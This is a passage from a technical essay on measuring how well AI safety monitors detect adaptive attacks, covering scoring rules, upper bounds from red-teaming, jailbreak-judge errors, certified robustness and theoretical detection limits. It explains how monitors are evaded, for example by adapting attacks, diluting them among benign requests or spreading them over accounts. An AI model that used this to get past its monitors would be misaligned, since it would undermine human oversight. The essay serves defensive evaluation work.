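Operators can use the same idea with a simple rival, such as a monitor that assigns every item a 1% probability. In the worked example, the real monitor easily beats this rival before the attackers adapt. If it keeps assigning probabilities of 48% and 0.10% afterwards, it loses to the rival on the new items, because it assigned only 0.10% to each of the 900 attacks it missed.

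The Brier score leads to the same conclusion. It is a *strictly proper* scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend testing experts with it instead of with calibration alone. The score is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration part + refinement part

The calibration part is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among items with the same stated probability. If attacks make up a share *p* of such a group, the group contributes *p*(1 − *p*), weighted by its size. Foster and Hart give the example of weather that alternates between rainy and dry days. Two forecasters can both be calibrated, but one who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days scores 0, while one who says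 50% every day scores 0.25.

| Monitor in the worked example | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0 | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |
| After adaptation, with the old probabilities | 0.0017 | 0.0098 | 0.0115 |
| After adaptation, with corrected probabilities | 0 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| A monitor that gives every item 1% | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

If the monitor keeps its old probabilities after the attackers adapt, it does worse than one that ignores the items. Correcting the probabilities makes it perfectly calibrated again, but only barely better than the monitor that ignores the items.

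Foster and Hart show how to make such corrections continually. The forecaster replaces each planned forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same planned forecast. In the long run, this removes the calibration part of the score without worsening the refinement part, even against an adversary.

All the Brier scores in the table look close to perfect because attacks are rare, so a score means little without a simple baseline for comparison. A strictly proper score rewards honest forecasts, but it doesn't stop an attacker from choosing items that are harder to recognise.

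### Attacks that nobody labels

All these methods require knowing the outcome of every round. Hart's proof assumes that both players remember all past outcomes, and weather forecasters find out whether it rained. But a monitor's operator usually learns the truth only about the items that someone reviews, mostly those that triggered an alarm.

If the operator in the worked example records every unflagged item as benign after the attacker adapts, 900 attacks go into the record as harmless. A monitor that corrects itself from this record will assign a 9% probability of attack to alarms and 0% to unflagged items. It will appear perfectly calibrated, because the record shows no attacks among the unflagged items. The theorem guarantees agreement with the recorded labels, even if those labels are wrong.

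Reviewing a random sample of unflagged items would help. A sample of 1,000 would contain, on average, about one attack before adaptation and nine afterwards. Some attacks may look harmless even to a careful reviewer, though. Random review is also much less useful if an attacker needs only one success, because a sample of 1,000 from nearly 99,000 unflagged items has about a 1% chance of including that attack.

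## What does a measured detection curve bound?

A detection rate measured against adaptive attacks is an upper bound on the worst-case detection rate. If a monitor catches 60% of the strongest attacks a tester found, its worst-case rate is 60% or lower, apart from sampling noise, and testing can't establish how much lower.

Write *A* for all the attacks that the threat model allows, *T* for the ones the tester ran, and *d*(*x*) for the true detection rate against attack *x*. Every attack in *T* is also in *A*, so

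lowest *d*(*x*) over *T* ≥ lowest *d*(*x*) over *A*

Adding attacks to *T* can only lower the left-hand side or leave it unchanged. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every attack in *A*.

The same holds along the whole ROC curve. If a tester draws one curve for each attack and keeps the lowest detection rate at each false-alarm rate, the true worst-case curve lies on or below the result. But an attack tuned to one threshold may be useless at another. In the earlier example, attacks that scored at the 98.5th percentile of benign items all got past a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the same monitor would catch them all, so a tester who ran only those attacks would measure 100% detection. That upper bound is correct but uninformative, because no detection rate can exceed 100%.

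Testers therefore have to search for attacks again at each threshold the operator might use. It makes sense to start with the threshold that has the highest false-alarm rate, because an attack that gets through at a 5% false-alarm rate also gets through at 1%. A low detection rate at 5% is then also an upper bound on the detection rate at every lower false-alarm rate.

### Sampling noise, the search gap and attacks outside the threat model

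Suppose a tester runs one attack on 50 items and the monitor catches 30 of them, or 60%. With thousands of items, the rate for this attack might turn out to be 65%. A better attack that the threat model also allows might bring detection down to 20%. A real attacker might then do something that the threat model had ruled out, such as spreading the attack over several accounts, and bring it down to 5%. The total error is

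60% − 5% = (60% − 65%) + (65% − 20%) + (20% − 5%)

Sampling noise accounts for −5 percentage points, the search gap (excluding that noise) for 45, and attacks outside the threat model for 15.

Sampling noise can push the result either way, and it shrinks as the tester adds items. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that common jailbreak test sets have only 100 to 500 prompts. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues expect the real uncertainty to be much larger, partly because real-world prompts may not resemble the test set.

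A confidence interval covers only sampling noise, which is how much the result would vary if the same tester ran the same attack on other items chosen the same way. In the example, testing 10,000 more items would give a narrow interval around 65%, but the other 60 points of error would remain.

The search gap can't be negative, and each stronger attack that testers find sets a minimum for it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the gap a model's "obscurity" to an attack. On small photographs, a defence called PixelDefend had 75% accuracy under the original kind of attack, and adversarial training had 47%. With a stronger attack, Uesato and colleagues cut PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10%, which implies a gap of more than 65 points. They could barely lower the accuracy of adversarial training.

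This example also shows why two upper bounds can't rank two systems. PixelDefend looked much better than adversarial training until someone searched harder for attacks. The new ranking isn't certain either, because 47% is still only an upper bound. A measured rate of zero is exact, because accuracy can't go any lower. Another defence in the same study fell from 75% to 0%, so the original measurement was exactly 75 points too high.

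Gaps of this size were not unusual in early work on images. The 2019 paper *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack* compares a new attack with several established ones and reports that each established one overstated accuracy by at least 50 percentage points in at least one case.

Ordinary mistakes widen the gap too. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that many attack programs, including versions in the four most used Python libraries, returned the last attempt of a search even if an earlier one had succeeded, so a tester could record a failure when the program had found a working attack. They propose six automatic checks for such problems, but like the 2019 checklist, these can't rule out a stronger attack. Beyer and colleagues ran one published attack on one language model in several reasonable set-ups, and its success rate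 varied between 71% and 85%.

The worst-case rate covers only attacks within the developers' threat model, and real attackers have no reason to stay within it. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who test a defence to keep to the threat model its developers stated. An attack outside it may be an important discovery, but it doesn't refute the developers' claim. If the developers in the example excluded the better attack from their threat model, the worst-case rate would rise from 20% to as much as 65%, but the monitor would be no safer. However, if real attackers can do less than the threat model allows, detection may stay above the worst-case rate.

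The bound also applies only to the version of the monitor that was tested. If the operator retrains the monitor, the old adaptive attacks become a static test set for the new version. They still give an upper bound, but probably a loose one.

### When no attack gets through

If a tester finds no evasions in *n* independent trials, the evasion rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, and it comes from the same calculation that gave the smallest benign sample for a false-alarm limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to prompts that try to draw harmful answers from a language model, and the arithmetic is the same for a monitor. With no successes in 520 trials, the success rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence, and with none in 2,100, it is below 0.14%.

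Kaur defends safety benchmarks against critics who consider them almost worthless, arguing that 299 trials without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This is fair as long as future attacks come from the same source as the tests.

An adaptive attacker's inputs come from a different source than the tester's. Kaur points out that the failures may all lie in a region that the tester almost never samples but that almost all real inputs come from. For example, a tester might write 520 attacks from 20 templates and see no evasions. The upper limit of 0.57% on the evasion rate then applies only to attacks that this tester would write from templates of this kind, and a template written by someone else could still succeed every time.

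Even for the tester's own attacks, 0.57% would be too optimistic, because variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together. If the templates have *m* variants each and the correlation between results within a template is *ρ*, the effective number of trials is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With about 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 attacks provide as much information as about 153 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 2%. Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate.

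Adaptive testing provides far fewer independent trials than attempts. Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert, each chosen based on the last, as a single trial. A second trial would need a fresh start with another person or random seed. If every campaign fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on a campaign's chance of success is 95% after one independent campaign and still 45% after five.

A failed campaign is more informative if it would probably have succeeded against a weak monitor. Kaur describes a hypothetical procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure then reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the procedure also succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, one failure would reduce the odds by only a factor of 1.5.

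Testers can estimate the 90% by running the same procedure on a system they know to be weak. Carlini and colleagues similarly recommend trying any new attack on deliberately broken models. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report the resulting success rate. The rate for acceptable systems is harder to estimate, because the tester needs a system known to be acceptable.

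### Four attack families on the same fifty items

Suppose a tester disguises each of 50 harmful requests in four ways, producing four attack families of 50 items each. The monitor's threshold is the same for all four.

| Attack family | Caught | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 1 | 98% |
| B | 47 | 3 | 94% |
| C | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| D | 30 | 20 | 60% |

An attacker who picked a family at random would face the mean detection rate of 85.5%. Always using family D would lower that to 60%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 46% to 72%.

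Only the upper end of this interval bounds the worst-case detection rate. The worst-case rate can't be higher than the true rate for any allowed attack, so if family D's true rate is at most 72%, the worst-case rate is too. The worst-case rate could still be below 46%, because an untested fifth family could have a detection rate of 10%.

An attacker may also be able to choose a different disguise for each request. The monitor then reliably stops only the requests that it catches in all four versions. If the misses for A, B and C all fall among the 20 requests missed in family D, the monitor catches 30 requests (60%) in every version. If no two families share a miss, 29 requests get through in at least one version, and only 21 (42%) are caught in all four. The true share is between 42% and 60%. The tester can't calculate it from the totals in the table, and so has to keep the result for each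 request.

For this reason, Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the most successful attack on each item first and averaging afterwards. Let *c*(*x*, *i*) be 1 if the monitor catches item *i* under attack *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. For *N* items,

(1/*N*) Σᵢ minₓ *c*(*x*, *i*) ≤ minₓ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *c*(*x*, *i*)

The left-hand side is the per-item figure, which is between 42% and 60% in the example. The right-hand side is the rate for the worst single family, which is 60%.

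The difference can matter even when the attacks have similar average success rates. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, notes that such attacks can succeed on different images. Carlini and colleagues also prefer the per-item figure, though they say the worst single attack often comes very close to it in practice. Their experience is mostly with images, and families of jailbreaks may overlap less in the items they succeed on. The per-item figure requires no extra attack runs once the tester has run every attack on the same items.

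The per-item figure applies if the attacker knows which disguise will work for each request or can keep trying. An attacker who must use one family of disguises for every request faces 60% at best, so a tester could usefully report both numbers.

### Why the lowest measured rate tends to be too low

The lowest of several noisy measurements is biased downward. Suppose ten families all have a true detection rate of 90%, and the tester runs 50 independent items from each. The measured rates will vary by chance, and the lowest of the ten will average about 83%. That is below the true rate of every family tested, so it isn't a valid upper bound on the worst case.

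The search gap instead makes the measured rate too high. A tester can't assume the two errors cancel out, because testing more items reduces the selection bias but doesn't close the search gap.

The simplest remedy is to rerun the worst family on fresh items. Those items weren't used to pick the family, so the new rate is an unbiased estimate for it. A tester with no fresh items can widen the interval instead. In the example, adjusting for having picked the lowest of four families raises the upper limit from 72% to about 75%.

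Per-item figures are even more sensitive to chance if the monitor's answers vary between runs. Suppose the monitor has a 95% chance of catching any version of any request, independently each time. In one run of all four families, it would catch only about 81% of requests in every version, although it is no weaker on some requests than on others. When Athalye and colleagues attacked two randomised image defences, they dealt with this problem by also calculating results that counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Even on this count, accuracy fell below 10% for one defence and to zero for the other.

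### A precedent in biometrics

ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), is the international standard for testing how well fingerprint readers and face recognition systems detect fakes, such as fake fingerprints and printed photographs. It groups fakes made by a common method into "species" and requires separate results for each. The basic error rate is the share of attacks from one species that the system accepts as genuine. A second measure is the highest such rate among the species that an attacker with given knowledge, skill, resources and motivation could use.

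*Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Class-Specific Sparse One-Class Multiple Kernel Fusion* (2019) writes the reporting rule as a formula:

overall miss rate = highest miss rate over all species tested

The standard illustrates the reason with two systems tested on ten species. One detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so its average is 90%. The other detects 85% of attacks from each species. According to the standard, the first system is worse for security unless something prevents attackers from using the tenth species.

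The jailbreak detector MTK, mentioned earlier, had a mean detection rate of 74% over twelve families on Llama-3, but its headline figure under the same rule would be 0.2%.

The ISO/IEC standard cautions that the worst result may not hold beyond the test that produced it. For fingerprints alone, testers could easily define tens of thousands of species of fake from current materials, and even a full test of those wouldn't apply to new materials. A more experienced tester may get a higher error rate from the same species, and two laboratories may not reproduce each other's results. The standard also suggests that testers assume an attacker always uses fakes of the best possible quality. That assumption gives a guaranteed minimum detection rate, but only "for the specific test set".

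A rule based on the worst type also depends on how the tester defines the types. If the tester in the four-family example merged families C and D, the monitor would have caught 75 of 100 attacks in the merged family, and the reported worst rate would rise from 60% to 75%. Splitting families further would lower the worst rate, but more of the drop would be noise because each family would have fewer items. Testers should define the families before they see the results. The standard defines types by production method, which is a reasonable model because the attacker chooses that method.

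Combining the worst miss rate with another number can hide it again. The 2019 face recognition paper also reports the average of the worst miss rate and the false-alarm rate. A system that accepts every fake of one species and never raises a false alarm scores 50%, the same as a system that rejects everyone.

### When the labels are wrong

The upper bound also assumes that every recorded evasion is a real attack. This is easy to get wrong with language models, because a tester who keeps rewriting a harmful request until the monitor no longer flags it may end up with a harmless request, which the monitor should not flag. Carlini and colleagues note that in malware detection, a disguised program counts as a successful attack only if it still does its damage.

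Testers usually have an automated judge, a language model, read each output and decide whether it is harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true criterion for success from the judge that stands in for it. Conclusions about safety concern the true criterion, but the published success rate depends on the judge. A larger sample reduces random variation but does not correct a judge's systematic errors.

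If the judge labels a real evasion as harmless, the measured detection rate is too high, but it is still a valid, if looser, upper bound. If the judge labels a harmless output as a successful attack, the measured rate can fall below the true worst case, and then it is no longer an upper bound. Suppose people check the 20 evasions in family D and find that 10 were harmless, while all 30 attacks that the monitor caught were real. The monitor then caught 30 of 40 real attacks, so the detection rate for family D is 75%, not the measured 60%.

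Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, measured how common the second mistake is. They ran five kinds of attack on four language models, using 100 harmful requests, and had people label 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had already called harmful. The labellers found only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. (The paper reverses the percentages for harmful and harmless, but it also says that outputs became rarer as the harm rating rose, which fits the counts.) The labellers weren't especially strict, since they counted an output as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work.

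Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs from each combination of model and attack. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. On one model's outputs, the AUROC of a judge called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because for some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

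These results probably understate judges' accuracy on ordinary outputs. One judge had already labelled every output in the sample harmful, so the sample left out the many plain refusals that judges classify easily. It also can't show how many harmful outputs the first judge missed. But an adaptive test also selects outputs that a judge labels harmful, so the high share of false successes is a serious problem when judges score such tests.

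A longer search makes the problem worse. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one harmless output in 1,000. If a search makes 800 independent attempts on one request and all produce harmless outputs, there is still a 55% chance that the judge records at least one success. One of the attacks in the audit makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the share of the judge's positives that people had confirmed.

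They recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first. For a small test, it is better to have people read every evasion the result depends on. In the four-family example, that means reading at most 29 outputs, 20 of them from family D.

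## What can be proved about detection against every attack?

Testing gives only upper bounds on a monitor's worst-case detection rate, so a guaranteed minimum requires a proof. A *certificate* is a proof that no attack within a stated set can push a score or error rate past a stated limit. Researchers have certificates for small changes to images and for edits to a few words of text, but these cover far fewer changes than an attacker can make by freely rewording a request.

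Other proofs limit detection from above. If attacks look enough like harmless items, no monitor can tell them apart, however good it is.

### Following a score through a network

*Interval bound propagation* is one of the simplest ways to get a certificate. It replaces every number in a neural network with a range and works out, layer by layer, how wide the ranges can become.

Take a tiny monitor with two inputs, 0.6 and 0.4, and an attacker who can change each by up to 0.1.

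1. The first input can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and the second from 0.3 to 0.5.
2. The first layer calculates the difference and the sum of the inputs, and replaces any negative result with zero. The difference is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The sum is between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. The score is the sum minus the difference, so it is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and at most 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

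If the threshold is 0.3, the method certifies that no allowed change can prevent the alarm. If the threshold is 0.5, it proves nothing, although the monitor would catch every version. The true score is the sum minus the difference, which equals twice the second input, so it never falls below 0.6. The method misses this because it combines the lowest sum, which requires the first input to be 0.5, with the largest difference, which requires the same input to be 0.7.

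Real networks have many more numbers, but the rule for each layer is the same. Write *W*⁺ for the layer's positive weights, *W*⁻ for its negative ones, *b* for its constants and *σ* for a function that never decreases, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Then

upper limit = *σ*(*W*⁺ · previous upper limit + *W*⁻ · previous lower limit + *b*)

lower limit = *σ*(*W*⁺ · previous lower limit + *W*⁻ · previous upper limit + *b*)

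The limits can be too pessimistic but never too optimistic. The pessimism usually grows with each layer, so the method works best on fairly shallow networks trained to keep the ranges narrow.

### Proved and attacked AUROC

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, used this method on image classifiers that have to detect foreign images, which belong to none of the classes the classifier was trained to recognize. In one test, the classifiers were trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the foreign images were photographs of house numbers. A classifier should have low confidence on a foreign image, so low confidence works as a suspicion score. The attacker can alter only the foreign images, and tries to raise the classifier's confidence by changing each pixel by up to 1% of the brightness range, which people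 can hardly see.

| Training method | Ordinary AUROC | AUROC under attack | Proved AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 0.976 | 0.037 | 0 |
| ACET | 0.966 | 0.880 | 0 |
| GOOD80 | 0.940 | 0.414 | 0.380 |

Outlier Exposure trains the classifier on foreign images, and ACET trains it on foreign images that an attack has already altered. GOOD80 uses interval bound propagation to compute an upper limit on the classifier's confidence, and trains the classifier to keep that limit low for the 80% of foreign images where that is easiest.

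A follow-up paper, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021), explains that the worst-case AUROC lies between the values in the last two columns. This is the AUROC that would result if the attacker raised the model's confidence on every out-of-distribution image as far as the rules allow.

The worst-case AUROC for ACET could be anywhere from 0 to 0.880. For GOOD80 it is between 0.380 and 0.414, apart from some sampling noise, because the attack used only 1,000 of the foreign images. The range for Outlier Exposure is almost as narrow, but only because the attack pushed its AUROC close to zero. The proved value of zero gives no information, since no AUROC can be lower. Only the GOOD80 figures show that the monitor keeps some ability to detect foreign images under every allowed attack, and roughly how much.

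This doesn't show that GOOD80 is the most robust of the three. ACET's proved zero may reflect the weakness of the proof method on a network not trained for it, and the network's true worst case could be well above 0.414. But high results under attack have often been wrong. Meinke and colleagues retested another method, ATOM, whose developers had reported an AUROC of 0.838 under attack on the same pair of image collections. The retest gave 0.086, using changes to the images only about a third as large. ACET again did well in the retest on ten classes, with 0.876, but a version for 100 classes fell to zero.

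They also retested GOOD80. The proved value was 0.375, almost the same as before, but their attack lowered the AUROC only to 0.674, while the earlier attack had lowered it to 0.414. A tester with only the later result would have overestimated the worst-case AUROC by about 0.26 or more. The proved value doesn't depend on how skilled the attacker is.

How much a developer can prove depends heavily on how different the two kinds of image are. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained a classifier on house numbers and used the small photographs as foreign images. With changes three times as large, the ordinary AUROC was 0.997 and the proved value was 0.981. In the original direction, the highest proved value was 0.569, and the classifier that reached it had an ordinary AUROC of only 0.755.

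### From a proved AUROC to a proved detection rate

By the inequality given earlier, a proved AUROC of 0.380 guarantees no detection unless the false-alarm rate is above 62%. Meinke and colleagues accept that their guarantees are not yet useful in practice, since most of their proved values are below 0.5. Their strongest results came from distinguishing photographs of animals from photographs of other things. When the other things were aircraft, the AUROC was 0.998 without an attack and 0.679 under attack, and the proved value was 0.674. A better proof could have raised that value by at most 0.005, so it was low because the monitor itself was weak.

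A developer who has already chosen a threshold *t* can skip AUROC and count directly. If *l*ᵢ is the lowest score that the proof allows for attack *i*, and there are *N* attacks in the test, then

proved detection rate = share of the *N* attacks with *l*ᵢ > *t*

This rate is a lower bound for an attacker who starts from those *N* attacks and makes only the allowed changes. It doesn't cover an attacker who starts from an attack unlike any in the test, so even a certificate depends on which starting attacks the tester chose.

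### Averaging over noisy copies

Interval bounds become too loose to use on large networks. *Randomised smoothing* avoids this problem by using only the network's outputs. The operator makes many copies of each input, adds random noise to each, runs the monitor on all of them and uses the average answer. If an attacker changes the input slightly, most of the resulting noisy copies would have been about as likely without the change, so the average can't change much.

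Suppose the noise has standard deviation *σ*, and the monitor gives the answer "attack" for a share *p* of the noisy copies, where *p* is more than half. The averaged answer is then certain to stay "attack" for every change smaller than

radius = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The radius is a straight-line distance calculated from the combined changes to all pixels. With *σ* = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 if 90% of copies look like attacks and 1.16 if 99% do.

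*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) applies this to out-of-distribution images. It proves that if a smoothed classifier has confidence *p* on an image, its confidence can't exceed *p* + √(2/π) Φ⁻¹(*p*) anywhere within the radius. For a confidence of 60%, the limit is 80%. Above about 66%, the formula gives more than 100% and so sets no limit, though changes smaller than the full radius have tighter limits.

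Franco and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original one. An operator who wants the guarantee therefore has to run the smoothed version, which takes many evaluations for each item. The operator also has to estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

### Certificates for text

Nobody can add a small amount of noise to a word, so the usual approach for text is to delete words at random. If an attacker edits *r* words and the monitor deletes each word with probability *p*, all *r* edited words disappear with probability *p*^*r*. In those cases the monitor reads exactly what it would have read without the edits. The smoothed score can therefore change by at most

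1 − *p*^*r*

An *edit* here means replacing, inserting or deleting a word. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses this limit as the standard certificate for edited text. For example, if a monitor deletes 90% of the words, scores an attack at 0.97 and has a threshold of 0.5, six edits can't lower the score below 0.501, but seven could bring it below the threshold.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes more words from longer texts. In a test on emails averaging 228 words, a spam filter with a minimum deletion rate of 90% classified 97.7% of emails correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary filter. The paper proves that an average of 6.25 word edits would not change the filter's answer. Raising the minimum to 95% increased this to 11.6 edits, about 5% of the average email, with almost no loss of accuracy.

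Spam suits this method because a few words are often enough to identify it. When the task was to predict a customer review's rating from one to five, accuracy fell from 69% to 57% at the 90% setting, and the certificate covered an average of only one edit. A monitor for harmful requests may have the same difficulty if the harmful part is a single clause that the deletions usually remove.

The certified set can be very large and still exclude paraphrases and translations of the original email. For the median email at the 90% setting, it contained at least 10³⁸ different texts, but all of them shared nearly all their words with the original.

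Deleting more words can't solve this. With a threshold of 0.5, the formula requires a deletion rate above 99.39% to guarantee the same answer after an attacker edits half of a 228-word email, even if the monitor's score is a perfect 1. Fewer than one and a half words would survive on average. A lower threshold would extend the guarantee to more edits, but more harmless emails would raise an alarm.

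Other certificates for text count changes in much the same way. *CluCERT* (2025) counts how many tokens (words or parts of words) the attacker has replaced. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes LipsLev, which counts edited characters and needs no random copies. Its developers divide each layer's output by the most the layer can amplify a change, so one edited character can move the final score by at most a fixed amount. Huang and colleagues note that LipsLev works for only one type of network, and that its accuracy and guarantees are much lower than those of their own method.

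These certificates fit an attacker who has to keep a text nearly intact. Biggio and colleagues tested such an attacker against spam filters, which failed completely once the attacker could change 30 to 50 words. The certificates cover only 6 to 12 edits, though the comparison is loose because the filters and emails were different. A jailbreak usually has no original text to preserve, so someone who wants a harmful answer can ask for it in any words that work. Huang and colleagues call edit distance only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that keep the meaning.

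### Certificates on a model's internal representation

If no simple distance between texts captures their meaning, a developer could try measuring distance inside the model, where texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Red-Teaming* for three classifiers of toxic text, which they had trained from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

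They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and recorded the list of numbers it produces just before its final step. Each list is a point in a high-dimensional space. They drew a box around the points, or several smaller boxes around clusters, and looked for the lowest score anywhere inside. The final step is a weighted sum followed by an increasing function, so the lowest score is at a corner of the box and they could calculate it exactly. This avoids the looseness in the two-input example because each number enters the sum only once.

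Every set of boxes contained points that the classifier would treat as harmless, even with a threshold low enough to catch every toxic text in the evaluation set. But a point in a box may not correspond to any text that someone could write, and Kezins and colleagues could not turn their points back into prompts. The result therefore rules out a guarantee for the whole box but does not demonstrate an attack.

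Even if the proof had succeeded, it would have covered only texts whose points fall inside the box. The single box for Llama-3.1-8B contained just 23% of the toxic texts not used to draw it. An attacker could look for wording that puts a text's point outside the box.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic points and calculated the share of the probability above the threshold, which was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. They call these shares probabilistic certificates, but each is an average detection rate over random draws from the fitted distribution, not a lower bound on the worst-case rate. They acknowledge that nobody has yet found a workable way to define which texts count as close in meaning.

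### A ceiling for every monitor

Computer science has well-known proofs that no program can answer certain questions correctly in every case. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) applies such results to the rules that language models' outputs have to follow. It also explains why they reveal little about detection rates. A guardrail can make infinitely many errors among infinitely many possible outputs and still have a tiny average error, and the paper's theorem doesn't determine how likely an attack is to succeed.

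A limit from statistics does give numbers. The *total variation distance* between two distributions, written *V*, is the largest difference in probability that they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Now take the event "this item raises an alarm". Its probability is the detection rate *d* for attacks and the false-alarm rate *a* for benign items. The difference between them can't exceed the largest difference for any event, so

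*d* ≤ *a* + *V*

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, derive the same limit from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result that the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 1 − *V*. The derivation doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so the limit applies even to a monitor with a secret design or unlimited computing power, and to a human reviewer who sees the same items.

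Averaging the limit over all false-alarm rates *u* gives a limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(*u* + *V*, 1) d*u* = ½ + *V* − *V*²/2

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues proved this for detectors of machine-written text in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), and noted that it holds for any two distributions.

| Total variation distance *V* | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false alarms |
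|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.99995 | 100% |

To detect 90% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, an operator needs attacks and benign items that barely overlap.

Even the best possible monitor may not reach the limit at the operator's threshold. Suppose attacks and benign items differ only in one feature, which 55% of attacks and 45% of benign items have, so *V* is 0.1. A monitor that flags every item with the feature reaches the limit, but its false-alarm rate is 45%. To bring that rate down to 1%, it can flag only one in 45 of the items with the feature, chosen at random. It then detects about 1.2% of attacks, while the limit at that false-alarm rate is 11%.

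### How would anyone know the distance?

A monitor's results give a lower bound on *V*, because *V* is at least *d* − *a*. In the worked example, 90% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate implies that *V* was at least 0.89 for the attacks in the test set. After the attackers adapted, detection fell to 10%, which implies only that *V* was at least 0.09. The new attacks might be almost indistinguishable from benign items, or a monitor that looks at something else might spot them easily. Showing that detection is impossible requires an upper bound on *V*, which testing a monitor cannot provide.

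Sadasivan and colleagues say *V* is extremely challenging to estimate for real text from a finite sample. They calculated it exactly for artificial sequences of three tokens and found that larger language models imitated the original distribution more closely. For text from GPT-2 models, they sorted all tokens into five groups and estimated the distance between the sequences of groups, which also fell as the models grew. But this grouping can hide most of the differences between two texts, so a small distance between the group sequences doesn't imply a small distance between the texts.

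A monitor's detection rate against an adaptive attacker can be at most *a* plus the smallest *V* the attacker can achieve within the threat model. A static test set doesn't reveal this limit.

### Pooling many samples

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the limit but argue that it is too pessimistic in practice, because a detector can often examine more than one item. Their example is a social media account that may belong to a bot. One post may be impossible to classify, but the account has many posts, all from the same source.

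If the samples are independent and the total variation distance *V* between the distributions of single attack and benign items is above zero, the distance for *n* items of each kind approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* increases. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC is at least proportional to 1/*V*², so halving *V* requires about four times as many.

In the example with the 55% and 45% feature, a monitor could count how many of an account's items have the feature. If it falsely flags 1% of harmless accounts, rather than 1% of items, it detects roughly a third of attackers when accounts have 100 items and about 98% when they have 500.

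Pooling items helps only if the attacker has to supply many of them and the operator can link them to each other. Someone who runs a spam campaign or sends propaganda every day has to supply many items. So does an AI agent that needs hundreds of steps to reach a harmful goal, though the steps of one task are rarely independent and the evidence may arrive after the harm. Pooling doesn't help against a person who needs only one answer, because that person supplies a single item. Attackers can also make their items harder to link by spreading them over many accounts.

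Mixing in harmless items also weakens pooling. If only a share *s* of an account's items are attacks, the distance per item falls from *V* to *sV*, and the number of items needed for detection rises by a factor of about 1/*s*². If an attacker hides each attack among nine ordinary requests, the operator needs about a hundred times as many items. A tenth of those are attacks, so the attacker can make about ten times as many attacks before being detected.

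### What imitation costs the attacker

An attacker could bring *V* down to zero by behaving exactly like an ordinary user, but would then do no more harm than ordinary users do. Suppose 80% of attacks include a particular harmful act, such as sending a password file to an outside address, and 1% of benign items include it too. The definition of *V* then implies that *V* is at least 0.79, however well the attacker disguises everything else.

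The limit first attracted attention in the detection of machine-written text, which differs from monitoring an agent. A student loses nothing if a machine-written essay reads exactly as if a person had written it, but an attacker who has to make an agent delete a company's backups can't make it act exactly like an agent that leaves them alone.

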